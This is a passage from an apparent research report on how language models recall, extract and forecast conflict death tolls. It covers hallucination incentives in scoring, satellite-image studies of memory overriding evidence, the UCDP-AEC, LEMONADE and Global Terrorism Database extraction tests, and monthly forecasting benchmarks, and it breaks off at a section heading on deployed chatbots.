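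With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2). Suppose a model's guess that a strike killed three people has a 20% chance of being right. The guess would score 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, so the model should answer "I don't know", which scores zero. With no penalty for wrong answers, the same guess would average 0.2 points, so guessing would score better.

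A later version of this work, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

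The researchers also tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and kept its answer only if it judged the two replies consistent. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had reason to reject it.

These results show that common tests favour guessing, but not how much of any particular chatbot's guessing comes from such tests. None of the examples involves death tolls. The airstrike study suggests that instructions matter, since GPT-3.5 gave exact tolls more often when Steinert and Kazenwadel told it to act as a military historian.

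### When a remembered disaster overrides an image

The closest controlled test of memory overriding evidence is a satellite-image experiment that Chen and colleagues published in November 2026. They kept the evidence fixed and changed only what the model might remember, though they measured reports of building damage rather than deaths.

The requests to the 27 models differed only in a short sentence before the question. In one example, the image showed the port of Beirut before the August 2020 explosion. A model correctly reported no damage until the request named the port, even though the request didn't mention the explosion.

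Naming the disaster site raised false damage reports on intact buildings from 7.4% to 12.6%, and adding the date raised them to 21.6%. Naming a place with no well-known disaster lowered false reports to 2.5%, but the models also detected less of the real damage in other images, 54.5% instead of 68.5%. If the same happens with death tolls, a model could overstate the toll of a small strike in a famous war zone and understate the toll of a large one in a place that rarely makes the news.

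Several results point to memory as the cause:

- The effect was larger for disasters that the models knew more about (rank correlation 0.55).
- Four disasters from 2025 and 2026 were too recent for some models to recognise. In open-weight models, which anyone can download, naming the place and date of an unrecognised disaster did not raise false reports (5.9% without the name, 3.6% with it). Attaching the place and date of a famous disaster to the same images raised them to 23.7%.
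- The models reported damage in 9.2% of responses to a plain grey image when the request gave a disaster's place and date, compared with 0.8% when it didn't.

The result for recent disasters was less clear in proprietary models, such as those from OpenAI and Google. Their rate of false reports rose from 1.4% to 3.5% even for disasters they did not recognise, and to 7.3% for famous ones.

Naming the place raised false reports by 5.6 percentage points when the models saw only an image of an undamaged area taken after the disaster. It raised them by 16.9 points when the models also saw an image from before the disaster, even though they could then check that nothing had changed.

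Leaving out the place name didn't fully remove the effect either, because the models could guess where an image came from. The researchers asked them to locate 204 images of undamaged residential areas in 34 countries and, in separate requests, to say whether the images showed damage. They classed a country as conflict-affected if UCDP had recorded at least 1,000 deaths there from conflicts involving a state in at least one year from 2014 to 2023. For images from countries that were not conflict-affected, open-weight models reported damage 19.3% of the time when they placed the image in a conflict-affected country and 6.9% when they did not. When they wrongly chose a conflict-affected country, they chose Ukraine 58% of the time, including for images from Canada.

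This comparison alone can't show that associating an image with a war caused the false reports. An image that looks damaged may also look like Ukraine, and dry landscapes were even more strongly associated with false reports than the guessed country was. A test in which the researchers named a country themselves is more convincing. In open-weight models, naming a country without a recent major conflict reduced false reports from 12.8% to 3.3%, while naming a conflict-affected country other than the real one raised them to 15.0%.

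The researchers also tried common safeguards, this time giving the place and date together:

| Safeguard | Increase in false reports that remained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 points | None |
| Telling the model to rely only on the image | 3.3 points | Detection of real damage fell by 21.3 points |
| Withholding damage reports with stated confidence below 95 out of 100 | 4.0 points | Detection fell by 20.8 points, and 26.2% of cases had no answer |
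| Answering only if five replies agreed | About 13 points, no improvement | 17.3% of cases had no answer |
| Taking a majority vote of all 27 models | 12.3 points | Not stated |
| Giving the model the true share of damaged buildings | 6.6 points | Someone must already know the answer |

The five-reply check failed, which shows that repeating a question can't be relied on to expose an error that comes from a model's memory. Agreement between different models isn't a reliable check either, as the majority vote shows, since the models may have learned about the same famous events.

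A version of this test for death tolls would give models a report of a strike that killed 3 people and change only the place name, using either a town known for a much deadlier strike or an obscure town. If the models overstated the toll more often for the well-known town, they would be relying on memory over the report. Reading a number from a short text is easier than judging damage from a satellite image, so the effect could be much smaller for death tolls.

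### What newer models and web search can fix

Web search should help most with rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, the models no longer did worse on questions about rare facts. Even a basic keyword search that supplied three paragraphs helped, especially with those questions. But the keyword search was slightly worse at finding passages about rare facts. Web search also can't find reports that aren't online.

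Larger models may still misremember the death tolls of little-known strikes. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) found that increasing a model's size mainly improved its memory for popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people's accuracy on rare ones. That estimate is too old to apply to the models of 2026, but a strike mentioned in two training documents is still likely to be harder to learn about than one mentioned in thousands.

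It may be harder to stop models from substituting a famous toll, because better memory can make this error worse. In the satellite study, the effect of naming a place and date grew by 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on texts that contradicted what they had learned, such as one giving London as the capital of Poland. The more often the subject appeared in training data, the more likely the models were to give the memorised answer instead of the one in the text, although model families varied considerably.

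The language of the question may also matter. According to *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), models recalled facts well in English, French, Swahili and Turkish, but also made more errors in those languages when they had to follow a text that contradicted their knowledge. Both studies used obviously false statements, which it can be sensible to ignore. A true report that a strike killed 3 people doesn't contradict a model's memory of another strike that killed 40, so a model may be more likely to accept it.

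A misleading document may still influence a model's answer after it is removed from the search results, because the model may remember it. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined how often six AI systems hedged their answers to research questions when they had a list of papers to read. Replacing a closely related paper reduced hedging by 47 percentage points if the system didn't remember that paper, but by only 14 if it did. Similarly, a chatbot asked about one strike could give the death toll of a famous one, even if none of its search results mention the famous strike.

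Guessing depends more on how developers train and test their models than on how much information the models have learned. GPT-5-mini declines to answer some questions, which suggests that newer models can improve, and search will reduce the number of questions they have to guess at. But Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions have no answer to find. A search for the death toll at the Omid hospital would return 143, 269 and more than 411, and a test that accepts only one of those numbers would still reward a model for giving a single figure without mentioning the uncertainty.

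## Tests in which models read a report and extract the death count

A model given a news report can take the death toll from the text instead of its training data, but it still has to work out which deaths in the report belong to the event.

In May 2014, a report from Islamabad described a gun battle near Landi Kotal, a town in northwest Pakistan. The battle had killed at least eight militants and two soldiers and injured three more soldiers. The report added that three separate bombings had killed six soldiers and a civilian on the same day. Simon, Olsen and colleagues, in *Abstractive Event Analysis of Armed Conflicts* (2025), use this article to introduce UCDP-AEC, a dataset that pairs news articles with the records UCDP's analysts made from them. To reproduce the analyst's record, a model has to take several steps:

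| Field | Correct entry | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the government side | 2 | Know that soldiers belong to the government side, and leave out the six killed elsewhere |
| Deaths on the militant side | 8 | Treat "at least eight" as 8 |
| Civilian deaths | 0 | Leave out the civilian killed in a bombing |
| Low and high total | 10 | Add 2 and 8, because the article never gives the total |
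| Date | 24 May 2014 | Count back one day from the article's date, because the battle happened "yesterday" |
| Militant group | TTP (the Pakistani Taliban) | Use background knowledge, because the article doesn't name the group |

The bombings happened on the same day as the battle, so the model has to separate them by place and kind of attack. If it added up every death in the report, it would answer 17. The report also quotes a newspaper about the two dead soldiers, and a model that counted them again would answer 12.

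Some articles give no death count. A January 2022 report from Cameroon describes how a woman's body was found on her farm after a shootout between security forces and suspected separatists. The correct record is one civilian death on Tuesday, the day of the shootout, although the body was found on Wednesday and the report came out on Thursday.

### The dataset and its first results

UCDP-AEC contains 11,363 articles in English, each with 14 fields. Two fields name the opposing sides, two give dates and four give the place. The other six cover deaths: those on each side, civilian deaths, deaths of people whose status is unknown, and UCDP's low and high estimates of the total. UCDP's best estimate of the total has no field because it is the sum of the first four of these.

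Simon and colleagues used only events that had a single source, took place on a single day and that UCDP had marked as clear. They excluded articles about more than one event, which often contain long tables of battle deaths with little context. These choices make the test much easier than an analyst's job. They also make it less representative of the world's wars. Syria accounts for 40% of the events, compared with 19% in UCDP's full database, and only four are from Brazil, where UCDP has recorded more than 12,000 events.

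UCDP can't share the articles its analysts read, so the researchers looked for copies in public web archives. News sites often update an article when the toll changes, and an archived copy may give a different number from the one the analyst saw. This seems to be a small problem, since 96.9% of the 130 copies checked fully matched the originals.

Simon and colleagues trained five small models on 10,064 articles about events before 2021 and tested them on 648 articles from 2022 or later. These are the percentages of answers that exactly matched UCDP's record:

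| Field | Text2Event | DEGREE | Flan-T5 | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on side A | 81.3 | 84.7 | 82.3 | 80.2 | 83.9 |
| Deaths on side B | 78.2 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 80.3 |
| Civilian deaths | 56.6 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 73.7 | 75.5 |
| Deaths, status unknown | 67.7 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Low total | 21.3 | 68.8 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 68.6 |
| High total | 15.3 | 81.6 | 82.1 | 78.2 | 79.7 |

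DEGREE and Flan-T5 did about equally well, and a gap of a point or two on 648 test articles could easily be due to chance. The largest of the five models has only 3 billion parameters, and the researchers present the results as a lower bound for later work. The leading models of 2026 would probably make fewer reading errors. But a general-purpose chatbot might not have learned UCDP's conventions, which the five models learned from thousands of examples.

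The low estimate of total deaths was the hardest death field to extract for every model except Text2Event. That estimate depends partly on how much an analyst trusted the source, which may not be clear from the article. UCDP's best estimate is zero for 7.3% of the events in the dataset, which Simon and colleagues take as a sign that the analyst doubted the report.

### A model trained on ten times as many articles

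In 2026, the University of Oslo's language technology group released a much larger version of the experiment. The group's *flan-t5-large · UCDP Conflict Event Extraction* describes a Flan-T5 model with 780 million parameters, which the group trained on 109,947 articles from UCDP's files. The test used 10,283 articles published between 2 January 2025 and 29 January 2026.

| Field | Exact answers | Root mean squared error |
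|---|---|---|
| Deaths on side A | 95.0% | 1.25 deaths |
| Deaths on side B | 94.4% | 5.49 deaths |
| Civilian deaths | 89.2% | 2.17 deaths |
| Deaths, status unknown | 87.0% | 2.29 deaths |
| Low total | 75.6% | 6.05 deaths |
| High total | 85.4% | 19.09 deaths |

LTG labels some of these fields "casualties", but they count only deaths. Every score except the one for unknown status is higher than the 2025 Flan-T5 model's. The extra training data probably helped, but the two tests used different articles, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

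The new model reads only the first 512 tokens of an article, so it can't use a death toll that appears further down. LTG also warns that the model will do badly on articles that describe several events or none.

### How a model can be usually right and still miss by a lot

The model gave the right high total for 85.4% of the articles, but its root mean squared error on that field was about 19 deaths. This measure squares each error before averaging, so a few large errors can raise it sharply even when most answers are right.

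It was wrong on about 1,500 of the 10,283 articles. The squares of its errors add up to

10,283 × 19.09² ≈ 3.75 million.

Different sets of mistakes could produce that sum. All 1,500 wrong answers could be off by 50 deaths, or one could be off by about 1,930 and the rest by 2. The mean absolute error would be 7.3 deaths in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

LTG publishes neither the individual errors nor the mean absolute error, so the pattern is unknown, but it may be closer to the second case. Simon and colleagues left root mean squared error out of their results because their models' errors on dates and deaths tended to be rare but large. For example, a model could make a very large error by extracting the toll for the whole war from an article about one strike.

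Whether this matters depends on how researchers use the numbers. A single error of 1,930 deaths would barely change a count of attacks that killed civilians, but it could more than double a small war's annual death toll.

The model got the low total wrong more often, in 24.4% of articles, but its errors were smaller, with a root mean squared error of 6.05 deaths.

### How zeros raise the score

Many of the correct answers in these tests are zero. In the Cameroon example, a program that always answered zero would be right about deaths on each side and deaths of unknown status, and wrong only about the civilian death. In the Landi Kotal example, it would get two of the four groups right.

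UCDP's rules also produce zeros. According to Högbladh, UCDP always records zero deaths for both sides when an armed group or a government deliberately attacks civilians. A model that recognises this kind of attack gets two of the six death fields right without reading any number.

Neither Simon and colleagues nor LTG report how well an always-zero program would score, but it is possible to work out a ceiling. If UCDP's best estimate is above zero, at least one of the four groups must have some deaths, so the program can get at most three of the four right. If the best estimate is zero, it gets all four right. Since 7.3% of the events in UCDP-AEC have a best estimate of zero, its average over the four groups can't exceed

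0.927 × 75% + 0.073 × 100% ≈ 77%.

The 2026 model averages 91.4% on the same four fields. That is clearly better than always answering zero, unless doubtful events are far more common in its test articles, but it is less impressive than "91% correct" sounds.

High accuracy on the group fields can be misleading. Text2Event got deaths on side A right 81.3% of the time, only a few points below the best model, but got the high total right only 15.3% of the time. It probably scored well on side A because the answer was so often zero. A program that always answered zero might beat Text2Event's 71% average over the four groups.

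Zhong and colleagues faced the same problem in 2023, when they treated extracting victim counts as a question-answering task. One of their three datasets had too many zeros, so they removed them. Their NT5-Gen model gave the exact number of injured people for 44.3% of the remaining articles in that dataset, compared with 50.1% and 81.3% in the other two. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the zeros may explain only part of the gap.

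The high total best shows how well a model counts deaths, because UCDP requires it to be at least one, so a program that always answered "zero" would always be wrong. But small tolls are common, so a program that always answered "one" might still do fairly well. A fair test would report that baseline too, and would separately score events with more than, say, 10 deaths.

### Reports in other languages

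All the articles in UCDP-AEC are in English, although many of the earliest and most detailed reports of attacks are in local languages. *LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses ACLED's data to build a test with 39,786 events in 20 languages, from January 2024 to January 2025. Two of the researchers work at ACLED. As in UCDP-AEC, each article has one main event.

ACLED's coders often combine several sources, so an article may not contain everything in ACLED's record. The researchers rewrote each location to match what the article supported. The other details include the number of deaths and, for some kinds of event, a yes-or-no field for whether the attackers targeted women.

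In the most relevant test, the model received the article and the correct type of event and had to fill in the details other than who took part. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no training on the dataset, had an average F1 of 84.6%. Aya Expanse, an open model with 8 billion parameters, reached 89.0% after the researchers trained it on the dataset.

| Language | GPT-4o, untrained | Aya Expanse, trained |
|---|---|---|
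| English | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| Arabic | 73.1% | 81.4% |
| Hebrew | 64.4% | 77.8% |
| Ukrainian | 74.4% | 87.5% |
| Burmese | 70.9% | 76.3% |
| Somali | 72.1% | 75.4% |
| Japanese | 94.4% | 92.6% |

These scores combine deaths with locations and other details, so they don't show how often the models got the death toll right. They also don't reliably show which languages the models read best. Nearly all the Japanese events are peaceful protests, which should be much easier than airstrikes because there are rarely any deaths to count. The low Hebrew and Arabic scores may reflect harder events as well as weaker language skills.

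When GPT-4o also had to identify the type of event and match the participants to ACLED's list of names, its F1 fell to 58.3%. If it got the event type wrong, every other detail counted as wrong, even a correct death toll. Semnani and colleagues conclude that for many languages the best models could perhaps supplement manual monitoring but not replace it, and that performance in Somali and Burmese still lags.

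Two other projects suggest how researchers might use extraction in practice. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025), a case study of Colombia, checked a model's answers on 514 randomly chosen articles. The model gave the correct number of victims for 89.7% of them and the correct type of victim for 84.6%. *Publication of a paper*, an announcement by the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, describes using language models to extract the number of people abducted in ACLED events, their gender and whether they were minors. The project doesn't cover deaths, but a similar method might fill the gap in tests on women and children killed.

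### Several reports of one attack

A dozen articles may report the same bombing, but a database should count its deaths only once. If a model reads two reports that a bombing killed eight people and treats them as separate attacks, the database will record 16 deaths. If it wrongly merges reports of two different bombings, the database may omit the deaths from one of them.

*Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, using the Global Terrorism Database. The database is a University of Maryland project that has recorded more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. Its experts had sorted 500 articles from February 2022 into 371 attacks. The model compared articles in pairs and judged whether they described the same attack.

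The model's precision was 0.36 and its recall score was 0.35. Many articles were digests that covered several attacks, so the researchers also had the model split each article by attack before comparing. This raised precision to 0.65 and the recall score to 0.66, and the model's groups exactly matched 203 of the experts' 371. The database's existing software, which compares the words in articles, matched 12.

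*The Global Terrorism Database*, a report by Colon, Evans and Hayden (2024) of the database's own team, describes the same experiments. All the automated methods produced fewer groups than the experts did, so in this test they were more likely to miss attacks than to duplicate them. This may be partly because each article, or each segment of a split article, could belong to only one attack. Older automated datasets had the opposite problem, and one that the team reviewed in 2016 listed more than 900 successful assassinations of Barack Obama.

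Linking reports also depends on dates and places, which models extract less accurately than deaths. LTG's 2026 model got the start date right for 70.1% of articles and the specific location for 48.9%. In the 2025 tests, Llama 3.2 3B got the date right only 41.5% of the time when the article was published on a different day from the event, as in the Landi Kotal case.

Even when the right reports are grouped together, their numbers may conflict because the toll has changed. Gu and colleagues give the example of an early report of five people injured and a later one of at least eight. GPT-4o mini read each article separately, so it could not tell which figure was newer. Colon and colleagues suggest giving a model all the reports of an attack at once, along with the database's rules for conflicting figures, but did not test this.

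### Suggestions for human coders

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a model could help people who make the final decision. GPT-4o mini suggested values for nine variables, including the numbers killed and injured. Three teams of coders each worked through 212 groups of articles, half with the suggestions and half without.

When there was a death count to record, the coders used the model's suggestion 79.4% of the time (about 84 of 106 cases). For injuries, they used it 67.8% of the time (about 66 of 97). These rates measure how often coders used the suggestions, not how often the suggestions were correct. A coder may accept a wrong number because it is already on the screen, or type in the right one without using the suggestion.

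The study's abstract reports that the suggestions cut coding time by 25%. Colon and colleagues give that figure only for groups containing wrongly matched articles, where the average time fell from 233 to 175 seconds. Across all groups, it fell from 236 to 197 seconds, or about 16%.

The models did much worse when there was nothing to extract. The researchers told eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to answer "NA" if the text did not contain the information. Experts had found none in 726 cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, answering "NA" in 284 of these cases (39%) and giving a value in the other 442. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "NA" in 24% and Mixtral 8x7B in 3%.

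These cases cover all nine variables, so the rate for deaths alone may be different. The result still shows a gap in the UCDP tests, which use only articles that describe a deadly event. In April 2021, the Global Terrorism Database's staff read 13,747 articles that software had already selected as relevant, and only 16.4% contributed to a record. If a model invented a toll for even a small share of the rest, it could add many false deaths.

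### When the report itself is wrong

Suppose an army announces that an airstrike killed 40 militants, and relatives later show that it killed 25 wedding guests. A model that reads the announcement and returns "40 militants" has extracted the figure correctly, but the figure is false.

UCDP-AEC mostly avoids this problem by using events with a single source. Simon and colleagues explain that an analyst with several sources may take some details from one and distrust parts of another, and that a model couldn't learn these choices from one article. The filter makes sense for training, but it removes the cases in which an analyst compares accounts and decides whom to believe. The events with a best estimate of zero test some of that judgment, but the researchers don't report separate results for them.

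A high score therefore means that a model usually reaches the same number as an analyst who relied on the same report. It is little evidence of how the model would handle the conflicting accounts of the Omid hospital strike, where an analyst mainly has to choose between numbers rather than find them.

### What monitors say about their own use

UCDP describes its event data as "manually curated and compiled". According to Högbladh, software helps to retrieve, filter, store and check the information, but only people can change the records. UCDP gave Simon and colleagues access to its source articles, and one of the researchers works at Uppsala University. The researchers present their models as tools to help coders, not replace them, and write that people must check the extracted records before anyone uses them for research.

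ACLED calls its dataset "researcher-led and researcher-coded", but it uses some automation, such as automatically generated tags for attacks on energy, health, education and housing infrastructure in Ukraine. The tags classify the target and don't replace the researchers' death counts. ACLED's staff helped to build LEMONADE, but ACLED's terms forbid using its data to train or test AI systems in a way that creates a substitute for it.

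The Global Terrorism Database, as described in December 2024, relied more on automation. Software narrowed an average of 2.2 million articles a day to between 10,000 and 13,000 a month, and people then identified the attacks and recorded the deaths. After the experiments, Colon and colleagues recommended better software for finding and grouping articles, but concluded that a fully automated database would not be accurate enough. They also proposed using a model to quickly publish a few provisional figures for each attack, which human coders would later replace.

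## Estimates of deaths for a whole country and month

Researchers have also asked models to predict how many people a conflict will kill in one country over the coming month. Unlike the answers in tests of memory and extraction, this number has not been published yet, so the model has to judge how violent the country usually is and whether the coming month will be different.

A model can give the right figure for most months and still be of little use. Suppose a conflict kills 100 people in each of ten months and 700 in each of the other two. A model that always answers "100" is exactly right for ten of the twelve months, but it gives no warning of the two worst. Its mean absolute error is (2 × 600)/12 = 100 deaths a month.

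### GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 on five countries

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2 on Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran. The test covered about 59 months per country between 2020 and 2024 and used ACLED's death counts as the reference. For each month, the model estimated the number of deaths and chose one of four labels: escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace.

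In the first round, the models answered from training alone. In the second, they also received material on the previous three months, including a summary of news articles, scores for how negative the news was and how hostile the reported events were, and ACLED's weekly death counts. These are the mean absolute errors, in deaths per month:

| Country | GPT-4, training alone | GPT-4, with news and counts | LLaMA-2, training alone | LLaMA-2, with news and counts |
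|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 447 | 447 | 625 | 572 |
| Sudan | 513 | 518 | 575 | 650 |
| Somalia | 326 | 363 | 345 | 370 |
| Israel | 218 | 94 | 94 | 229 |
| Iran | 176 | 97 | 371 | 377 |

Some of these figures are probably wrong. GPT-4's results for Israel with the extra material exactly match LLaMA-2's results without it on every measure. GPT-4's results for Ethiopia are also identical in both rounds, although the paper's text describes an improvement. Someone may have copied columns into the wrong place, so the largest improvement in the table, from 218 to 94 for Israel, is unreliable. In the three countries without this problem, GPT-4's error fell by 45% for Iran, barely changed for Sudan and rose by 11% for Somalia.

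The paper also gives no simple baseline to compare these errors with. If ACLED recorded an average of 50 deaths a month in Iran, a program that always answered zero would have an error of 50, lower than GPT-4's 97.

Nemkova and colleagues also converted the models' death estimates into labels. GPT-4 got 83% of the labels for Somalia right from training alone, which they take as a sign that it had learned useful general patterns. But its scores are exactly those of a program that gives the same label every month. With three labels, that program would identify every case of one label and none of the others, so its average recall would be 1/3 and its average precision 0.83/3, or 0.277. GPT-4 scored 0.333 and 0.277. Its scores for the other four countries in that round fit the same pattern.

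The pattern also appears in the labels GPT-4 chose directly for Sudan, which seem to have been the same every month, before and after war broke out in April 2023. Developers trained these models after much of the test period had ended, so the forecasts could have drawn on training data about some of the events the models were supposed to predict.

### News coverage and escalation in 22 countries

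In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, a larger study that followed in July 2026, Nemkova asked whether models do worse on wars that the English-language media neglect. To measure coverage, she divided the number of English-language news articles about conflict in each country by the number of events ACLED recorded there from January 2020 to February 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, a 224-fold difference before rounding.

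The ratio measures attention per event, so Ukraine, at 4.21, is in the middle group even though it has the most articles (1.1 million). Israel and Palestine count as separate countries, so Israel's ratio may be too high if articles about strikes on Gaza count towards Israel while ACLED records the strikes in Palestine. ACLED also misses events in places with few reporters, so the true gap could be wider.

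In this test, Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered yes or no to whether deaths over 30 days would exceed 130% of a recent baseline, rather than estimating a number. They received only the country's name and the dates. The test used 660 cases, 30 from each country, and deaths exceeded the threshold in 132 of them.

Llama answered "yes" in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least coverage per event, but deaths escalated in only 53 of them. GPT-4o answered "no" in all 120 cases from the four countries with the most coverage per event (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland). It was right in 115 cases but missed all five escalations, so its F1 score was zero, because F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers.

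Nemkova concludes that the models put countries into categories instead of forecasting. The results for individual countries support this, but they make media coverage a less convincing explanation. Llama answered "yes" every month for 13 of the 22 countries, including Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, which had the most coverage per event. A country's general reputation for war would explain those answers at least as well as a lack of news. Nemkova acknowledges that the study can't establish a cause, since neither company has published its training data.

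### Why a simple regression did better

Nemkova compared the models with a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. It used eleven features of the previous 30 days, such as total deaths, the deadliest single event and whether deaths were rising. It did not use the country's name. The numbers of answers below follow from the precision and recall scores in the study:

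| Method | "Yes" answers | Correct "yes" answers | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 660 | 132 | 20% | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 78 | 30% | 0.402 |
| Llama, name and dates only | 456 | 110 | 24% | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, name and dates only | About 275 | 68 | 25% | 0.333 |
| Llama, with event counts | 201 | 42 | 21% | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 154 | 24 | 16% | 0.168 |

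The regression had a large advantage. It had learned from 968 earlier cases, and it used the recent deaths that determined what counted as an escalation. Llama and GPT-4o had to say whether deaths would rise above a baseline without being told what it was. Without recent information, giving the same answer for a country every month is a fairly sensible strategy. In this part of the test, the models lacked some of the information the regression had, although Nemkova writes that they had all of it.

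She then gave the models the number of ACLED events in each of three earlier months, and their overall scores fell. She thinks this happened because they tried to interpret the trend without a baseline for each country. For example, 200 events might be unremarkable in Myanmar but alarming in South Sudan.

Part of the fall comes from how F1 combines precision and recall. In the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama went from 210 "yes" answers to 70. Its precision rose from 25% to 30% and its false alarms fell from 157 to 49, but it now missed 32 of the 53 escalations, so its F1 dropped from 0.403 to 0.342. Answering "yes" at random in a third of these cases would score about 0.29, so Llama did slightly better than chance even though its score had fallen.

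Across all 22 countries, however, Llama's precision with the event counts was 21%, about what random answers would achieve, and GPT-4o's was 16%, which is worse than random.

The choice of evidence probably contributed. The models got counts of events, not deaths, and the counts stopped before the 30 days the regression used. Those 30 days were informative, since a rule that answered "yes" whenever deaths in the last two weeks were more than 1.3 times those of the two weeks before had a precision of about 29%. Nemkova chose event counts because death counts often arrive later, and she leaves other kinds of evidence to future work. The test doesn't show how the models would have done with the regression's eleven features.

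### Forecasts that give a range of deaths

Entrants in the VIEWS prediction challenge had to estimate how many people might die, which a yes-or-no forecast leaves out. They could do this for whole countries, for small areas within Africa and the Middle East, or for both. Hegre and colleagues describe 24 contributions from 13 teams, which used data up to April 2024 to forecast deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The reference was UCDP's best estimate of deaths in conflicts that involve a state.

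Most country-months (87%) have no such deaths, and a few have thousands. A single number can fail to show a small chance of many deaths. For example, if a country has a 1% chance of 120 deaths next month and a 99% chance of none, the average is 1.2 deaths and the most likely toll is zero. The organisers therefore asked teams for 15 to 1,000 possible tolls for each month, with more likely tolls appearing more often. Teams could also submit a single number, which the organisers turned into a range.

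The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. It is the average distance between the forecast's possible tolls and the actual toll, minus half the average distance between two possible tolls picked at random from the forecast. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

Suppose there is a 25% chance of 40 deaths and a 75% chance of none. Three forecasts would score as follows:

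| Forecast | Score if nobody dies | Score if 40 people die | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 (the average) | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 0, 0, 0 and 40 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 |

The last forecast has the best expected score because it includes both outcomes in the right proportions.

Simple forecasting methods are hard to beat. For 2018–2023, treating a country's last 12 monthly tolls as the possible outcomes scored 49.4, and forecasting zero everywhere scored 56.8. Carrying the last known month forward did much worse, at 158.2, mostly because it scored 679 for 2023. That forecast assumed that deaths would stay at their October 2022 level throughout 2023, presumably including deaths in Ethiopia's war, which ended in November 2022.

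These scores can't be compared with GPT-4's errors, because they cover all countries, most of them peaceful, and count different deaths. The challenge also offers no direct comparison, because none of the 24 contributions asked a chatbot for a number. Some teams used related technology. One extracted topics from more than six million news articles and combined them with each country's conflict history.

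Statistical forecasts also make large errors. PRIO (2025) published VIEWS forecasts of 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine in 2026, less than half of the 59,600 already recorded for 2025. PRIO noted that the forecasts tend to be too low. According to the same announcement on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024. New wars are the hardest to predict. The ten countries in the forecast for 2026 did not include Iran, where missiles hit the school in Minab that February.

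### What is known about the models of 2026

No published test seems to cover a leading 2026 model's estimates of a country's monthly death toll. The closest evidence comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasts about real events. Some of its questions use ACLED data, but the answers are probabilities of yes-or-no outcomes.

By July 2026, the best AI systems on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That result covers economics, sport, politics and other subjects, with no separate score for conflict. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate their current performance.

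The ACLED questions can be very easy. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a system that used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and web search on 400 ForecastBench questions, including 40 based on ACLED. Half of those 40 asked whether a figure, such as deaths in Finland, would rise more than tenfold, and the answer was "no" every time. The other 20 asked whether there would be any increase, and the answer was "yes" for five of them. Murphy notes that all the methods did well on the ACLED questions because the outcomes were so lopsided. Doing well on them is therefore little evidence that a model could estimate next month's deaths in Sudan.

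A model that forecasts poorly alone may still improve a statistical forecast. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) combined a statistical forecast with the answers of four open models, including the Llama model from Nemkova's study. The models had no web search, and each answered without seeing the statistical forecast. On 72 ACLED questions, the average squared error of the probabilities fell from 0.155 to 0.149, but the size of the improvement is uncertain with so few questions.

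The older results are therefore weak evidence of what the best current systems can do. Nemkova did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, or models that search for their own evidence. A current model that can run code could download UCDP's data and build a statistical forecast itself. It might also give too much weight to a country's reputation, as Llama seems to have done, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

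A direct test could ask current models for a range of possible tolls and compare their scores with those of the benchmark based on the last 12 months. The months tested would have to fall after the models' training data ends. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, chose the 2026 Middle East conflict for that reason and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers about its early stages. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. These ask for a value instead of the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, for example the death toll that the forecaster thinks has a 10% chance of being exceeded.

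## What deployed chatbots say about wars, and attempts to influence it

A chatbot with web search can look up a death toll instead of recalling it, but it can still give a wrong answer even when it copies every number correctly from an accurate page.

### How a search-based answer can go wrong

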